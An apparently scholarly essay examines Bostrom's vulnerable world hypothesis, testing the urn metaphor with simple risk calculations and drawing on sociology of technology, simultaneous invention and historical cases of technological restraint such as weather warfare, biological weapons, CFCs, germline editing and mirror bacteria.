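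To get from the claim about the urn to the formal statement, Bostrom needs the premise that people who keep inventing in the default condition will eventually draw a black ball. This could be true because they will in time acquire every important capability, as the technological completion conjecture implies. It could also be true if every path of technological development leads to a black ball, or if people deliberately look for one.

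Real inventors have advantages over the explorer because there are many of them and they can return to research that others abandoned. Bostrom suggests a more realistic urn, with "a throng of scuffling prospectors" reaching in for gold, glory and citations. This makes the bridging premise more plausible by describing how many people search and what rewards they hope for, so the premise is partly about society. Someone who defends the hypothesis as a claim about the space of possible technologies has defended only the statement about what the urn contains.

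Nielsen remarks in a footnote that most technologies will never be discovered, because the number of possible objects is exponentially large and some search problems are probably intractable for any foreseeable computer. A strand of DNA only 300 letters long can take about 10¹⁸⁰ forms, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Nielsen does not use this to argue against Bostrom. But if it is true, the mere presence of a black ball in the urn gives little reason to expect that anyone will find it.

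Bostrom has a good reply, which is that different designs can provide the same capability. People learned to fly after trying only a tiny fraction of possible aircraft designs. But the reply is weak for a danger like ice-nine, which might depend on one rare arrangement of molecules.

Bostrom ties the strength of his case for policing and global governance to the probability that the hypothesis is true, so the difference between the two claims matters for policy. Someone might be 90 per cent sure that the urn contains a black ball, since it contains everything people could ever invent, but think there is only a 20 per cent chance that continued research would reach one if it does. The relevant probability is then 0.90 × 0.20, or 18 per cent. A defender who answers the charge of determinism by defending only the claim about the urn cannot still use the 90 per cent figure to argue for surveillance.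 The bridging premise needs its own evidence, especially about how well societies can refuse or delay dangerous technologies.

### Whether the hypothesis is trivial

The word "sufficiently" causes a different problem. If "sufficiently exits" means only that stabilization has succeeded, the hypothesis is that disaster will come unless people do whatever prevents it. Then nothing could count against it, because a defender could say that any civilization that survived must have sufficiently exited the default condition.

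Bostrom avoids this because an observer can check the three features of the default condition (limited policing, limited global governance and diverse motives) without knowing whether the civilization survives. If somebody published a recipe for making a lethal virus cheaply, and vaccines and air filters contained every outbreak while all three features remained, the civilization would have survived without leaving the default condition. If it went on to reach technological maturity in the same way, without extreme luck, the hypothesis would be false.

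Some vagueness remains because Bostrom treats anarchy as a matter of degree, but he requires historically unprecedented policing or governance for a sufficient exit from it. After a narrow escape, a defender therefore cannot count a modest measure, such as background checks on laboratory staff, as enough. The Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, also falls short. Bostrom cites it as a success, but it was a treaty among sovereign states. If such agreements could deal with every future danger, his hypothesis would be false.

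Defining the default condition by three features also means that a civilization could leave it and still be in danger. Bostrom notes that stronger policing or governance could in theory make civilization more vulnerable, for example if leaders with extensive surveillance powers became more likely to make foolish decisions. This could not happen on the empty reading, because any exit that ended in disaster would be insufficient by definition.

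Ćirković objects that the three features matter only after somebody has invented a technology. This is not quite right, because the desire for money and status influences what people try to invent, and an agreement not to develop a weapon solves a global coordination problem. Still, Bostrom's definition does not mention how funders choose projects or laboratories decide what to investigate, so it leaves out much of what scholars of social shaping study.

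Nielsen also finds the definition interesting because it describes a type of civilization mostly by what it lacks. This makes the hypothesis bolder, since many possible societies would lack near-perfect policing and reliable global governance, and Bostrom expects devastation in nearly all of them if they keep inventing. A critic could refute him by showing that some likely form of society could keep inventing safely without either.

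Maxwell Tabarrok makes a narrower charge of triviality in the discussion below his essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022). He argues that worldwide surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient against a technology such as a cheap engineered virus, "unless the definition of type-1 vulnerability trivially assumes that it is". He says it isn't necessary because vaccines, drugs or protective equipment might work instead, and it isn't sufficient because a state with total surveillance might not bother to stop pandemics. One commenter had replied that calling a technology a black ball already assumes that protective equipment won't save civilization and that many people can obtain the technology, so only something like mass surveillance could stop them in time.

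The commenter is right that a black ball is destructive by definition, but it takes evidence to show that the urn contains one. The definition also doesn't make surveillance the only remedy. Tabarrok's vaccines would also work if they were affordable and arrived soon enough.

### Technology in the broadest sense

Because Bostrom counts institutional designs, organizational techniques and ideologies as technology, a black ball could be a new form of social organization. He describes a "runaway mob" that kills anyone who refuses to join and grows more formidable as it spreads. He also imagines an invention, perhaps a clever use of cryptography and economic incentives, that lets criminal enterprises grow much larger or do much more damage. His examples therefore go beyond machines, and in these two the technology is part of society rather than an outside force acting on it.

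This breadth weakens another part of his argument. Whether people will join a murderous mob or believe a murderous ideology depends on their circumstances, their loyalties and what they think of the alternatives, all of which institutions can influence. No physical constant determines it. The argument from nature therefore supports the hypothesis much better for bombs and pathogens than for social inventions.

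Under the broad definition, technological development also "continues" in almost any society where people have new ideas, so in practice the only way to avoid the predicted result is to leave the default condition. Under a narrower definition, limited to machines and laboratory techniques, a society could halt development and still improve its laws and institutions. The hypothesis remains conditional in form, but people have less choice about whether development continues than the word "if" suggests.

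The remedies come out of the same urn, because a better method of verifying treaties or a workable design for world government also counts as technology. Tabarrok concludes that if humanity discovered all possible technologies at once, including ideas about coordination, it would be safe. Another commenter asks readers to imagine this happening tomorrow. Protective technologies would still have to be built and distributed around the world, and they may have to work everywhere all the time, while a weapon may need to be used only once in one place. This is a convincing objection to Tabarrok's conclusion, but he has still identified a complication for Bostrom. Bostrom treats development and the default condition as separate matters, but the research that produces a black ball might also produce the institutions that let civilization survive it.

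### The burden of proof

Bostrom remarks that it would be unreasonable to be "at all confident" that the hypothesis is false. This standard is more demanding than it sounds, because even someone who gives the hypothesis a 10 per cent chance of being true is 90 per cent confident that it is false.

Someone can doubt the hypothesis without being complacent. It combines at least three claims, namely that some means of mass destruction that could become a black ball is physically possible, that people will reach it if they keep inventing, and that ordinary treaties, partial restrictions and protective technologies will not prevent the devastation. A reader who is completely unsure might give even odds to the first claim, to the second if the first is true, and to the third if both are true. The probability that all three are true is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, so this reader is 87.5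 per cent confident that the hypothesis is false. Bostrom could answer that even odds are too low because the urn may contain many black balls and one is enough. He may be right, but he doesn't provide the estimates needed to settle it. His case is stronger if he means only that nobody should be nearly certain that the hypothesis is false.

Nielsen thinks that the hypothesis is not empirically testable in the usual sense. If somebody invented a cheap technology that wiped everyone out, that would refute the belief that the world is safe, but it would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. Survival so far doesn't refute the hypothesis either, since Bostrom sets no date for the disaster. Nielsen thinks people can still judge the hypothesis more or less plausible from what they know, and that fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics should give them pause because probably nobody suspected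 such things in advance. In his view, these judgments depend heavily on professional background. Physicists, chemists and biologists have often seen simple rules produce shocking results, and he suspects that most people have a weaker sense of how much nature can still surprise us.

Nielsen calls the opposite view the "Friendly World Hypothesis". It holds that people are extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if they stay in the default condition. He describes it as a very rough converse of Bostrom's hypothesis. He chose not to make it the exact negation so as to leave room for positions in between. The two hypotheses also use different thresholds, since Nielsen writes of civilization being extinguished and Bostrom of losses that start at 15 per cent of the population. Even strong doubts about Bostrom's hypothesis are therefore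 a poor reason to feel safe. Someone who thinks that continued development in the default condition has a 40 per cent chance of ending in devastation would reject his hypothesis, since 40 per cent is not "extremely likely", but could hardly call the world friendly.

Nielsen calls the friendly world the "incumbent position", which many technology enthusiasts accept as obvious. He held it implicitly for most of his life. He thinks it made sense when even medium-scale destruction was very difficult, but that the science of the past hundred years should make people seriously consider that it is wrong. He complains that some people refuse to discuss whether the world is friendly, and so choose the incumbent position without having to argue for it. This is a fair complaint against anyone who wants all research to go ahead without restriction, because that policy depends on the answer.

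Bostrom's critics can similarly ask him for evidence. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), grants that Bostrom does not claim that the actual world is vulnerable. But he notes that the paper appeared while many people in technology were warning that small groups could do more and more damage, and that he had yet to see a data series showing this trend. The lack of such a trend weakens the case for taking drastic measures soon, though it would not refute a hypothesis about everything that people might one day invent.

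Ćirković argues that the burden of proof falls on anyone who calls it impossible to map future technologies, because experts have often declared things impossible that later became routine. He admits that this does not show that the mapping problem can be solved. A government would need some evidence that it can be solved before relying on the map to keep black balls in the urn.

The burden of proof therefore depends on the proposed action. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) warns of "Pascal's mugging", in which a multitude of tiny probabilities of enormous harm or benefit overwhelm rational decision-making. It argues that before any risk hypothesis influences a decision, people should be confident about bounds on its probability and impact, and should look for other hypotheses whose probability multiplied by impact is at least as high. The paper is just as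 critical of physicists who declared an experiment safe enough because they had shown the probability of disaster to be small. Bostrom gives no lower bound for the probability of his hypothesis. This matters little if the proposal is to screen DNA orders, but a great deal if it is to monitor everyone on Earth. For worldwide monitoring, the competing dangers would have to include lasting totalitarian rule, which Brewer thinks such a system would make much more likely.

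## Invention as drawing balls from an urn

Bostrom's urn makes it seem obvious that people who keep inventing will eventually draw a black ball if there is one. This conclusion depends on three features of the urn: the balls have their colours before anyone reaches in, nobody can tell a ball's colour without taking it out, and nobody can put a ball back. Invention might differ from the urn in any of these respects.

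Bostrom qualifies the rule against putting balls back. He allows that a vulnerability would end if a society lost the ability to make the weapon, although stockpiled weapons could outlast that ability. He doesn't expect such a loss to be permanent. In his story of easy nukes, the survivors pass the secret to later generations, who would rediscover it even if it were forgotten, once they resumed nuclear physics. The assumptions about colours and blind draws matter more, because the long-run danger depends on whether people can lower the risk from one draw to the next.

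### Constant risk

Suppose that each draw has the same chance p of producing a black ball. The chance of making n draws without one is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.001, the chance of drawing no black ball is about 37 per cent over 1,000 draws and about 5 per cent over 3,000.

Now suppose that funders, regulators and scientists learn to avoid nine black balls in ten. The risk per draw falls to 0.0001, and the chance of getting through 1,000 draws rises to about 90 per cent. But after 10,000 draws it is back to 37 per cent. The added caution gives people ten times as many draws before they face the same danger. On this point, the urn model supports Bostrom's view that a fixed standard of caution, however high, can't keep people safe for ever.

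These inputs are only illustrative, because nobody knows the real risk per draw, or even what counts as a draw. MacKenzie and Wajcman quote a description of technical change by Gilfillan, an early sociologist of invention, as "a perpetual accretion of little details". Such details are hard to count, but how they are counted barely changes the chance of disaster. If one historian counts a new aircraft engine as one draw and another counts it as ten, each of the ten carries about a tenth of the risk.

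In a finite urn, the risk of drawing a black ball would rise rather than stay constant, because each white ball people remove leaves a larger share of black ones. If the urn holds a million balls, 1,000 of them black, the risk starts at 0.001 and doubles by the time people have removed half a million white balls. The technological completion conjecture roughly implies that people will empty the urn, in which case they would draw every black ball in it.

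People also need some clue to a ball's colour before they can choose which balls to draw. Bostrom admits that differential technological development "doesn't really make sense" in the original urn, where every colour comes as a surprise. He therefore suggests giving the balls textures that correlate with their colours. Suppose that 90 per cent of black balls feel rough, but so do 10 per cent of the others. If people left every rough ball in the urn, the risk per draw would fall from 0.001 to about 0.0001. But they would also give up about 111 white or gray balls for each black one they avoided. Nearly every refusal would be a mistake when judged on its own, so many people would oppose even a wise policy of this kind.

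Bostrom's point that many people are searching for inventions also matters. If nine research groups in ten avoided every black ball and the tenth took no care, the average risk per draw would again be 0.0001. But the black balls that the careful groups avoided would stay in the urn, where the careless group could still draw them.

### Falling risk

The calculation changes if people keep getting better at avoiding black balls. Let p₁ be the risk on the first draw, p₂ the risk on the second if the first was safe, and so on. The chance of surviving n draws is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). If the draws never end, people have some chance of surviving forever only if every risk is below 1 and the risks add up to a finite number. When p is small, 1 − p is close to e⁻ᵖ, so the chance of survival is close to e raised to minus the sum of the risks. If that sum grows without limit, the chance of survival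 shrinks to zero.

For example, suppose the risk starts at 0.001 and falls by 1 per cent with every draw. The risks then add up to 0.001 ÷ 0.01, or 0.1, and the chance of never drawing a black ball is about 90 per cent. Half of the total risk comes in the first 69 draws.

Risk that falls more slowly may still lead to certain disaster. Suppose the risk is 1 in 1,000 on the first draw, 1 in 1,001 on the second, and so on. The risk per draw approaches zero, but the sum of the risks grows without limit.

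| Risk per draw | Chance of no black ball in 1,000 draws | In 10,000 draws | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.001 | 37% | 0.005% | 0 |
| Always 0.0001 | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| 1/1,000, then 1/1,001, then 1/1,002 and so on | 50% | 9% | 0 |
| 0.001, falling by 1% with every draw | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If the risk of drawing a black ball falls by 1 per cent with each draw, people will probably never draw one, even though the urn contains black balls and research never stops. To defend his prediction that they will draw one, Bostrom needs a reason to think that the risk will not fall fast enough to prevent it. The urn metaphor gives no such reason, because it leaves out everything that might lower the risk.

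Risk could fall because people become better at recognising dangerous research or agreeing to avoid it, or because some inventions change the colour of balls still in the urn. If cheap vaccines and good air filters were already in use everywhere, a pathogen that would have been a black ball might be only a gray one. Other inventions make the remaining balls darker, and Bostrom fears that DNA synthesis machines could be among them. If the risk fell only because states acquired unprecedented powers of policing or global governance, the world would have left the semi-anarchic default condition, and the hypothesis could still be true. Critics therefore have to show that the risk could fall fast enough without such powers.

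### Bicycles and missiles

Many scholars of technology would object to the urn metaphor because they don't think inventions exist ready-made before anyone looks for them. In *The social construction of facts and artefacts* (1984), the sociologists Pinch and Bijker applied to machines a rule that sociologists had recently adopted for studying science, which is to explain true and false beliefs in the same way. X-rays are real and N-rays, which a French physicist announced in 1903, are not, but a sociologist who follows the rule does not explain the belief in X-rays by saying they exist. Pinch and Bijker likewise would not explain a machine's success by saying it worked, because people disagree about what counts as working.

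Their best-known example is the bicycle. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists manufacturers, athletic young riders, women cyclists and opponents of cycling among the groups that mattered to the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s. The young men enjoyed a fast machine that took nerve to ride, but others saw it as dangerous. When makers introduced air tyres to reduce vibration, racing cyclists scoffed at them until riders who used them began to win. Rosen, in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, describes how it took nineteen years for low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres to become the standard design. *The Social Construction of Technology* explains that, on this theory, designers stop when the relevant groups accept that a machine works for them, which need not mean that it works in some objective sense.

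If this is right, the urn is a poor model of how people arrived at the modern bicycle. Its design was not already fixed in 1870, and different riders might have settled on a different one. The theory explains less about what a weapon does once it is built. The Castle Bravo bomb was far more powerful than its designers had agreed it would be. Social groups decide whether anyone builds a bomb and what kind, but their agreement about its power does not determine how many people it kills.

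Missile guidance is a harder case for Bostrom, because it could help to devastate civilization. The sociologist MacKenzie argues in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance, that the accuracy of nuclear missiles was not a natural or inevitable result of technological change. Engineers and military organisations pursued accuracy through one weapons system after another, and politics influenced what they tried to achieve.

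MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines* (1996), explains how such progress can look inevitable. He argues that a steady technological trend is partly a self-fulfilling prophecy, because designers use it to set their targets. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, computer designers broadly agreed on how quickly supercomputers would improve. One estimate was a factor of ten every five years. The designer of the ETA10 supercomputer told MacKenzie that he had decided it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. An expert told him to expect chips about four times as fast, so he planned to get the remaining factor of 2.5 by using several processors at once. Designers also avoided aiming much higher than the forecast, because that would have raised the cost and the risk of failure.

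Everyone in that industry wanted faster computers, but MacKenzie thinks prophecies can fulfil themselves even when many people dislike the result. Some people disliked greater missile accuracy because it might make a nuclear first strike attractive. They often felt unable to resist it, since they assumed that it was inevitable and that no arms control agreement could stop it. MacKenzie thinks their failure to oppose it helped make it possible. Accuracy matters for Bostrom's "safe first strike", his example of a Type-2a vulnerability, because an attacker has to hit an enemy's missiles precisely to destroy them on the ground. People would approach this black ball through decades of deliberate work toward a known goal, which is very different from a blind draw.

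A different urn represents MacKenzie's argument better. It starts with one red ball and one white ball, and each ball drawn is returned together with another of the same colour. Mathematicians call this a Pólya urn. The share of red balls eventually settles, but at the start any final share is as likely as any other, and the first few draws have the most influence on the result. The economist Brian Arthur, whose work MacKenzie draws on, used urns of this kind to model how one of several competing technologies can take over a market. If the two colours stand for two directions of research, each success attracts more money and engineers to the same direction. An outcome that looks inevitable after a thousand draws may therefore result from a few early choices that could easily have gone the other way.

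MacKenzie's history weakens the idea that technology has its own momentum, but much of Bostrom's worry remains. Managers who dislike mechanization may still mechanize because they assume that their rivals will and that any firm that holds out will go bankrupt. If they are right, a manager who abandons this belief alone only ruins the firm. The rivals have to change their expectations together, and Bostrom says the world cannot reliably achieve that kind of coordination in military matters.

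MacKenzie also warns that historians may fail to notice choices. Engineers and managers can most easily justify a decision by calling it technically necessary, so they have an interest in hiding the alternatives. Habit can also hide alternatives, because people who have always made something one way may not be able to imagine another. A historical record that shows no alternatives is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

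### Simultaneous invention

The best evidence against this emphasis on choice is that people often make the same discovery independently. Heilbroner cited this pattern as evidence that inventions come in a nearly fixed order. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases, including calculus, which Newton and Leibniz developed separately, and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers at the American patent office on the same day. In a line that MacKenzie and Wajcman quote, Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the boat and the steam engine, is not the steamboat inevitable?" They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once a culture has the necessary components.

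In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton argued that independent multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries credited to one person would also have been made by others if they had not given up when they saw that someone had beaten them. If Merton is right, lists like Ogburn and Thomas's greatly understate how often researchers converge on the same discovery.

MacKenzie and Wajcman reply that inventions that look the same often differ in important ways when examined closely. This is a strong argument against the view that a particular design had to appear. It matters less for Bostrom's argument, because different designs can provide the same capability.

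A more serious problem is that a list of multiple discoveries can't include anything that everybody missed. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people, each reaching for one of 1,000 apples at random. Nobody would reach for about 368 of the apples, one person would reach for each of another 368, two people for each of 184, and three for each of 61. These figures are close to Merton's, who had counted 264 multiple discoveries, 179 of them involving two discoverers and 51 involving three. So chance could produce about as many coincidences as Merton found even if more than a third of the apples were never picked.

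Price's apples also show that a discovery becomes harder to miss as more people search. If 3,000 people reached for the same 1,000 apples, only about 50 apples would remain. There are more researchers now than in Price's day, and they crowd around useful, prestigious or well-funded problems rather than choosing at random. Someone is therefore likely to draw a black ball that lies near something many people want, but one that nobody has a reason to approach could stay in the urn for a very long time.

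Nearly all the inventors on these lists also belonged to connected societies, where they could read the same journals and hope for similar rewards. Their matching inventions show that such societies rarely depend on one particular inventor, but not that a society with other aims would have invented the same things. Peoples without contact provide a better test, and the results are mixed. People in the Americas and in Eurasia independently developed farming, cities and writing. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay animals, but there is no sign that anybody there built a cart, perhaps because they had no large animals to pull one.

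The atomic bomb is the closest thing to a test case for a dangerous technology. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb four years after the Americans, with help from spies, and Bostrom cites historical work suggesting that it would have succeeded within another year or two without them. Keeping the bomb secret would therefore not have preserved the American monopoly for long. But after Hiroshima, Soviet scientists knew that a bomb was possible, and their government badly wanted one because its rival had it. The case is thus strong evidence that military rivals converge on the same technology, but much weaker evidence about what would have happened if nobody had built the first bomb.

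### Mapping the possible technologies

Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats innovation as random. He thinks the urn may suit a philosophical thought experiment but is a very crude picture of the real world. He overstates his case when he writes that Bostrom mentions technology policy just once, since the topic comes first in Bostrom's list of policy implications. But he is right that Bostrom says much more about controlling people who might use a dangerous invention than about where inventions come from.

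Ćirković would look for the black balls in advance by mapping the "tech tree", a term from strategy games in which players must acquire some technologies before others become available. He thinks a map of the real tree is possible because even a brilliant invention depends on many steps of development and testing, each of which engineers can usually explain in terms of technologies they already have. He compares the task to repairing a car, which has tens of thousands of parts, though a good mechanic has a rough mental map of what the groups of parts do and which are likely to fail. Planners could likewise use an incomplete map of technology to decide where to be careful.

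The comparison with a mechanic makes the proposal look stronger than it is, because a mechanic has seen many cars break down and nobody has experience of technologies that don't exist yet. Ćirković's main resource for these is exploratory engineering, in which researchers ask what known physics permits and what human scientists could plausibly reach. It might have identified the atomic bomb once physicists understood fission, but not in 1900, when they didn't know about the nucleus. Ćirković acknowledges that if nobody has predicted a technology, its connection with existing knowledge is probably weak. He also grants that critics could point to harms that work through culture, which would be even harder to predict than a new bomb. For example, advances in neurotechnology could make it possible to corrupt public debate.

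A good map could also be dangerous. Bostrom notes that risk assessment can increase risk by producing information that helps people do harm. A map that showed governments where the black balls are could give the apocalyptic residual the same information, and Ćirković doesn't say who should be allowed to read it. The map would be safer if it marked only broad areas of research to avoid, but governments would then have to restrict more harmless work, as they would if they refused every rough ball.

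Ćirković calls the mapping project "completely orthogonal" to the question of technological determinism, meaning that people can support it whatever they believe about determinism. The map could contain probabilities as well as fixed connections. Even a map with only fixed connections would show where people could go, not where they will go, which depends on many cultural factors. In a note, he gives the example of forecasts of cheap, widespread nuclear power. He thinks they failed because of unwise political decisions in the 1970s and 1980s, not because engineers had misjudged what was possible. Even if those decisions were wise, a technology can appear on the map without people ever using it widely.

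Bostrom's amendments bring the urn closer to this tree. Besides textures and many hands, he adds strings or elastic bands between some of the balls, so that pulling out one drags out others. People looking for a harmless capability could therefore acquire a dangerous one too. For example, work on cheaper fuel for power stations could lead to laser enrichment of uranium. He also makes the urn tubular, so that some technologies can be reached only after others, as on the tree's branches. Ćirković acknowledges this passage in a note, but calls it only a "mild deviation" from the black ball metaphor.

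Bostrom's advice to slow some technologies and speed up others makes sense only in the amended urn, where the balls' textures give people clues they can act on. But his claim that "we will eventually reach" a black ball comes from the original urn, where people have no clues. In the amended urn, the risk of each draw depends on how well people can judge a ball by its texture and whether they are willing to leave the rough ones in the urn.

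## Whether dangerous technologies can be refused or delayed

Someone who recognises a dangerous line of research can leave it alone, but this averts the danger only if everyone else does too, for as long as research continues. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture implies that they will not. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development efforts "effectively cease". He repeated the conjecture in *Superintelligence* (2014).

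The conjecture is about capabilities, not particular machines, so it is compatible with many different histories. Bostrom accepts that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen at another time and place, or there might be a slow trickle of invention instead. He also writes that people who obtain a capability may never use it, so the conjecture would hold even if every government could make smallpox in bulk and none did.

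Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be too difficult to reach even with endless effort. Or people might never develop a technology that they could develop, even as other research continued, which would amount to a successful refusal. He expects refusals to fail because research elsewhere opens indirect routes and improves instruments and understanding, until even a tiny effort is enough. Suppose a dangerous device would cost $1 billion to develop today, and general progress halves the cost every five years. After fifty years it would cost about $1 million. A ban would then have to restrain thousands of companies and university departments instead of a few governments.

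Bostrom doesn't insist that the conjecture is strictly true, and he also gives a weaker version, in which people obtain most of the important capabilities. The weaker version supports the vulnerable world hypothesis less than it seems to, because people have the most reason to avoid the dangerous capabilities. A civilization could therefore obtain nearly all the others and still lack those. To rule this out, Bostrom needs to explain why people would build even the technologies they fear.

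### Competition between rivals

Dafoe's military-economic selection provides such a reason. Several groups learn of a new technology, and each is free to ignore it. One adopts it and becomes richer or stronger in war. It can then more easily expand or threaten its neighbours, who must copy the technology or lose land, markets and independence. After enough time, nearly every surviving group uses the technology, including some that would have preferred a world without it. Even a small advantage is enough if it lasts. If two economies start equal and the adopter's grows by 3 per cent a year while the refuser's grows by 2, the adopter's will be more than two and a half times as large after a century.

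In this account, the pressure comes from other people, so technology needs no momentum of its own. An old remark holds that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe replied in a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Actual defeats can be rare because governments and firms try to foresee them. Dafoe compares this to aircraft designers testing wings in a wind tunnel instead of crashing one plane after another.

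Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years from the early seventeenth century. They brought gunsmiths under central control and paid them not to make guns, which protected a social order with the samurai at the top. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannons and promised to return with more ships. A revolution followed within fifteen years, and the new government sent people abroad to learn everything they could about Western industry. Dafoe concludes that Japan's choice lasted only as long as the Western powers allowed it to.

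He exaggerates when he says that Japan lost the technology of firearms, since gunsmiths there went on making matchlocks in small numbers. But his conclusion still holds, because old matchlocks would have been no more use than swords against Perry's guns. Just as strikingly, Japan's government held back a militarily decisive technology for more than two centuries, helped by having no strong rival at home and by the sea, which kept foreign rivals away.

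Selection should therefore be weak where a group has no rivals within reach, where a technology gives its adopter little advantage, or where rivals can detect a violation early enough to respond. In the last case, nobody has to build a weapon merely for fear that others are building it in secret. Dafoe thinks military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, although governments still act out of fear of falling behind an adversary.

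Cremer and Kemp doubt that competition between more or less rational states explains every strategically powerful technology. They point out that people used glass and steam engines in ceremonies for centuries before putting them to practical use. This is good evidence that selection can be very slow, but both technologies spread once somebody found a profitable use for them.

Selection also acts more strongly on some of Bostrom's types of vulnerability than on others. A state that could safely strike first would have an enormous advantage, so its rivals would be under great pressure to acquire the same ability. But states would gain almost nothing from a pathogen that would kill their own populations. Competition could still hasten the development of such a pathogen, because states and firms want cheap DNA synthesis and better gene editing, which could make dangerous viruses easier to build.

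### Restraint and lack of interest

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists many technologies that people delayed or abandoned, and asks whether AI could be another. The list includes radiological weapons known as "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft, and Edward Teller's plan for a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. It also includes most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because unbuilt weapons are less well remembered than existing ones. He also thinks people tend to assume that an abandoned project would never have worked.

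His warning about memory is sound, but his list mixes very different cases. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody thought of it, and nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as risky. Neither case is much evidence of whether people can refuse something they want. The abandoned nuclear programmes are stronger evidence, but states gave them up when others already had the bomb. Bostrom's hypothesis depends on whether anyone acquires a dangerous capability, so even many refusals may matter little if one state goes ahead.

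The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applies a stricter test. A case counts only if somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back out of concern about harms that would not directly affect them. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists biological weapons, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and human genetic engineering as plausible cases, but the group has not investigated them. Applying the test to these cases, and to weather warfare, separates real refusals from cases where people gave up little.

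### Weapons that governments gave up

During the Vietnam War, the American military seeded clouds over enemy supply routes, hoping to lengthen the monsoon and turn the roads to mud. In 1976 the United Nations General Assembly adopted the ENMOD convention, a treaty that forbids hostile changes to the environment with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. Cremer and Kemp write that the treaty seems to have curtailed further research, and cite it as evidence that states can cooperate to reverse a technology.

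The dates weaken their example, because the Americans stopped the flights in 1972, after newspapers had reported them and four years before the General Assembly adopted the treaty. Nobody had shown that the extra rain did much to disrupt the enemy's supplies, so the states that joined gave up a weapon of doubtful value. The treaty bans only hostile use of the technology, and several governments still seed clouds to bring rain. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can block action. No state is known to have used weather as a weapon in the half century since, though none has had a strong incentive to do so.

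Biological weapons are a harder test. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the military cause until 1992.

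Military-economic selection explains fairly well why the United States gave up biological weapons while the Soviet Union secretly kept developing them. The United States had nuclear weapons, and its officials thought germs too slow and unpredictable for the battlefield, so it could stop without feeling much weaker. Soviet leaders saw more value in the weapons and could hide the work in laboratories that looked civilian. But selection doesn't explain everything. The Americans stopped before they had any assurance about the Soviet programme, and the secret Soviet advantage did not force them to start again. The convention did not stop at least one member from developing the weapons, but it is still in force, its members have maintained a strong norm against them, and no government openly claims to have them.

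### A profitable chemical

Giving up chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, came closer to a real sacrifice, because companies made good money from using them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which every member state of the United Nations has since joined. Each country enforces the phase-out through its own laws, members restrict trade with countries outside the treaty, and a common fund helps poorer countries pay for the change.

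Violations of the Montreal Protocol can be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again, and others soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities took action and the emissions fell. Biological weapons makers could not be monitored in the same way, because a hidden laboratory need not release anything.

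The Montreal Protocol also succeeded because chemical companies could sell replacements, so countries could give up CFCs and keep their refrigerators. Bostrom imagines a case that partly removes this advantage, in which CFCs were far more useful to industry and caused dramatic but delayed damage to the climate. Governments would have had to give up much more for a much later benefit, and the treaty might have looked more like the long struggle over carbon dioxide. The real case is good evidence that states can phase out a valuable technology when they can detect violations and have affordable substitutes, but not that people can avoid discovering one. They had already made CFCs for decades and still know how.

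### Human embryos and mirror bacteria

Human germline editing means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos in a way that descendants inherit. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

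More than seventy countries prohibit pregnancies with edited embryos, and this restraint survived its first known violation. Countries also give up little by refusing. Clinics can already test embryos for many inherited diseases and select healthy ones, so few couples need editing, and a government that wanted smarter or stronger citizens would have to wait twenty years for them. In 2025 several professional bodies for gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year moratorium, while an American company, Preventive, raised about $30 million to investigate whether embryo editing could be made safe. Both developments suggest that the technology is being delayed, and that people are already discussing when the delay should end.

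In all the cases so far, people restrained the use of a capability that somebody already had. These cases don't contradict the completion conjecture, which doesn't predict what people will do with their capabilities. Mirror-image bacteria are a better test because nobody has made them. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and living things build their proteins almost entirely from one form and their DNA from the other. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might not recognise such a cell, and that the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it. It could then spread through ecosystems and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants.

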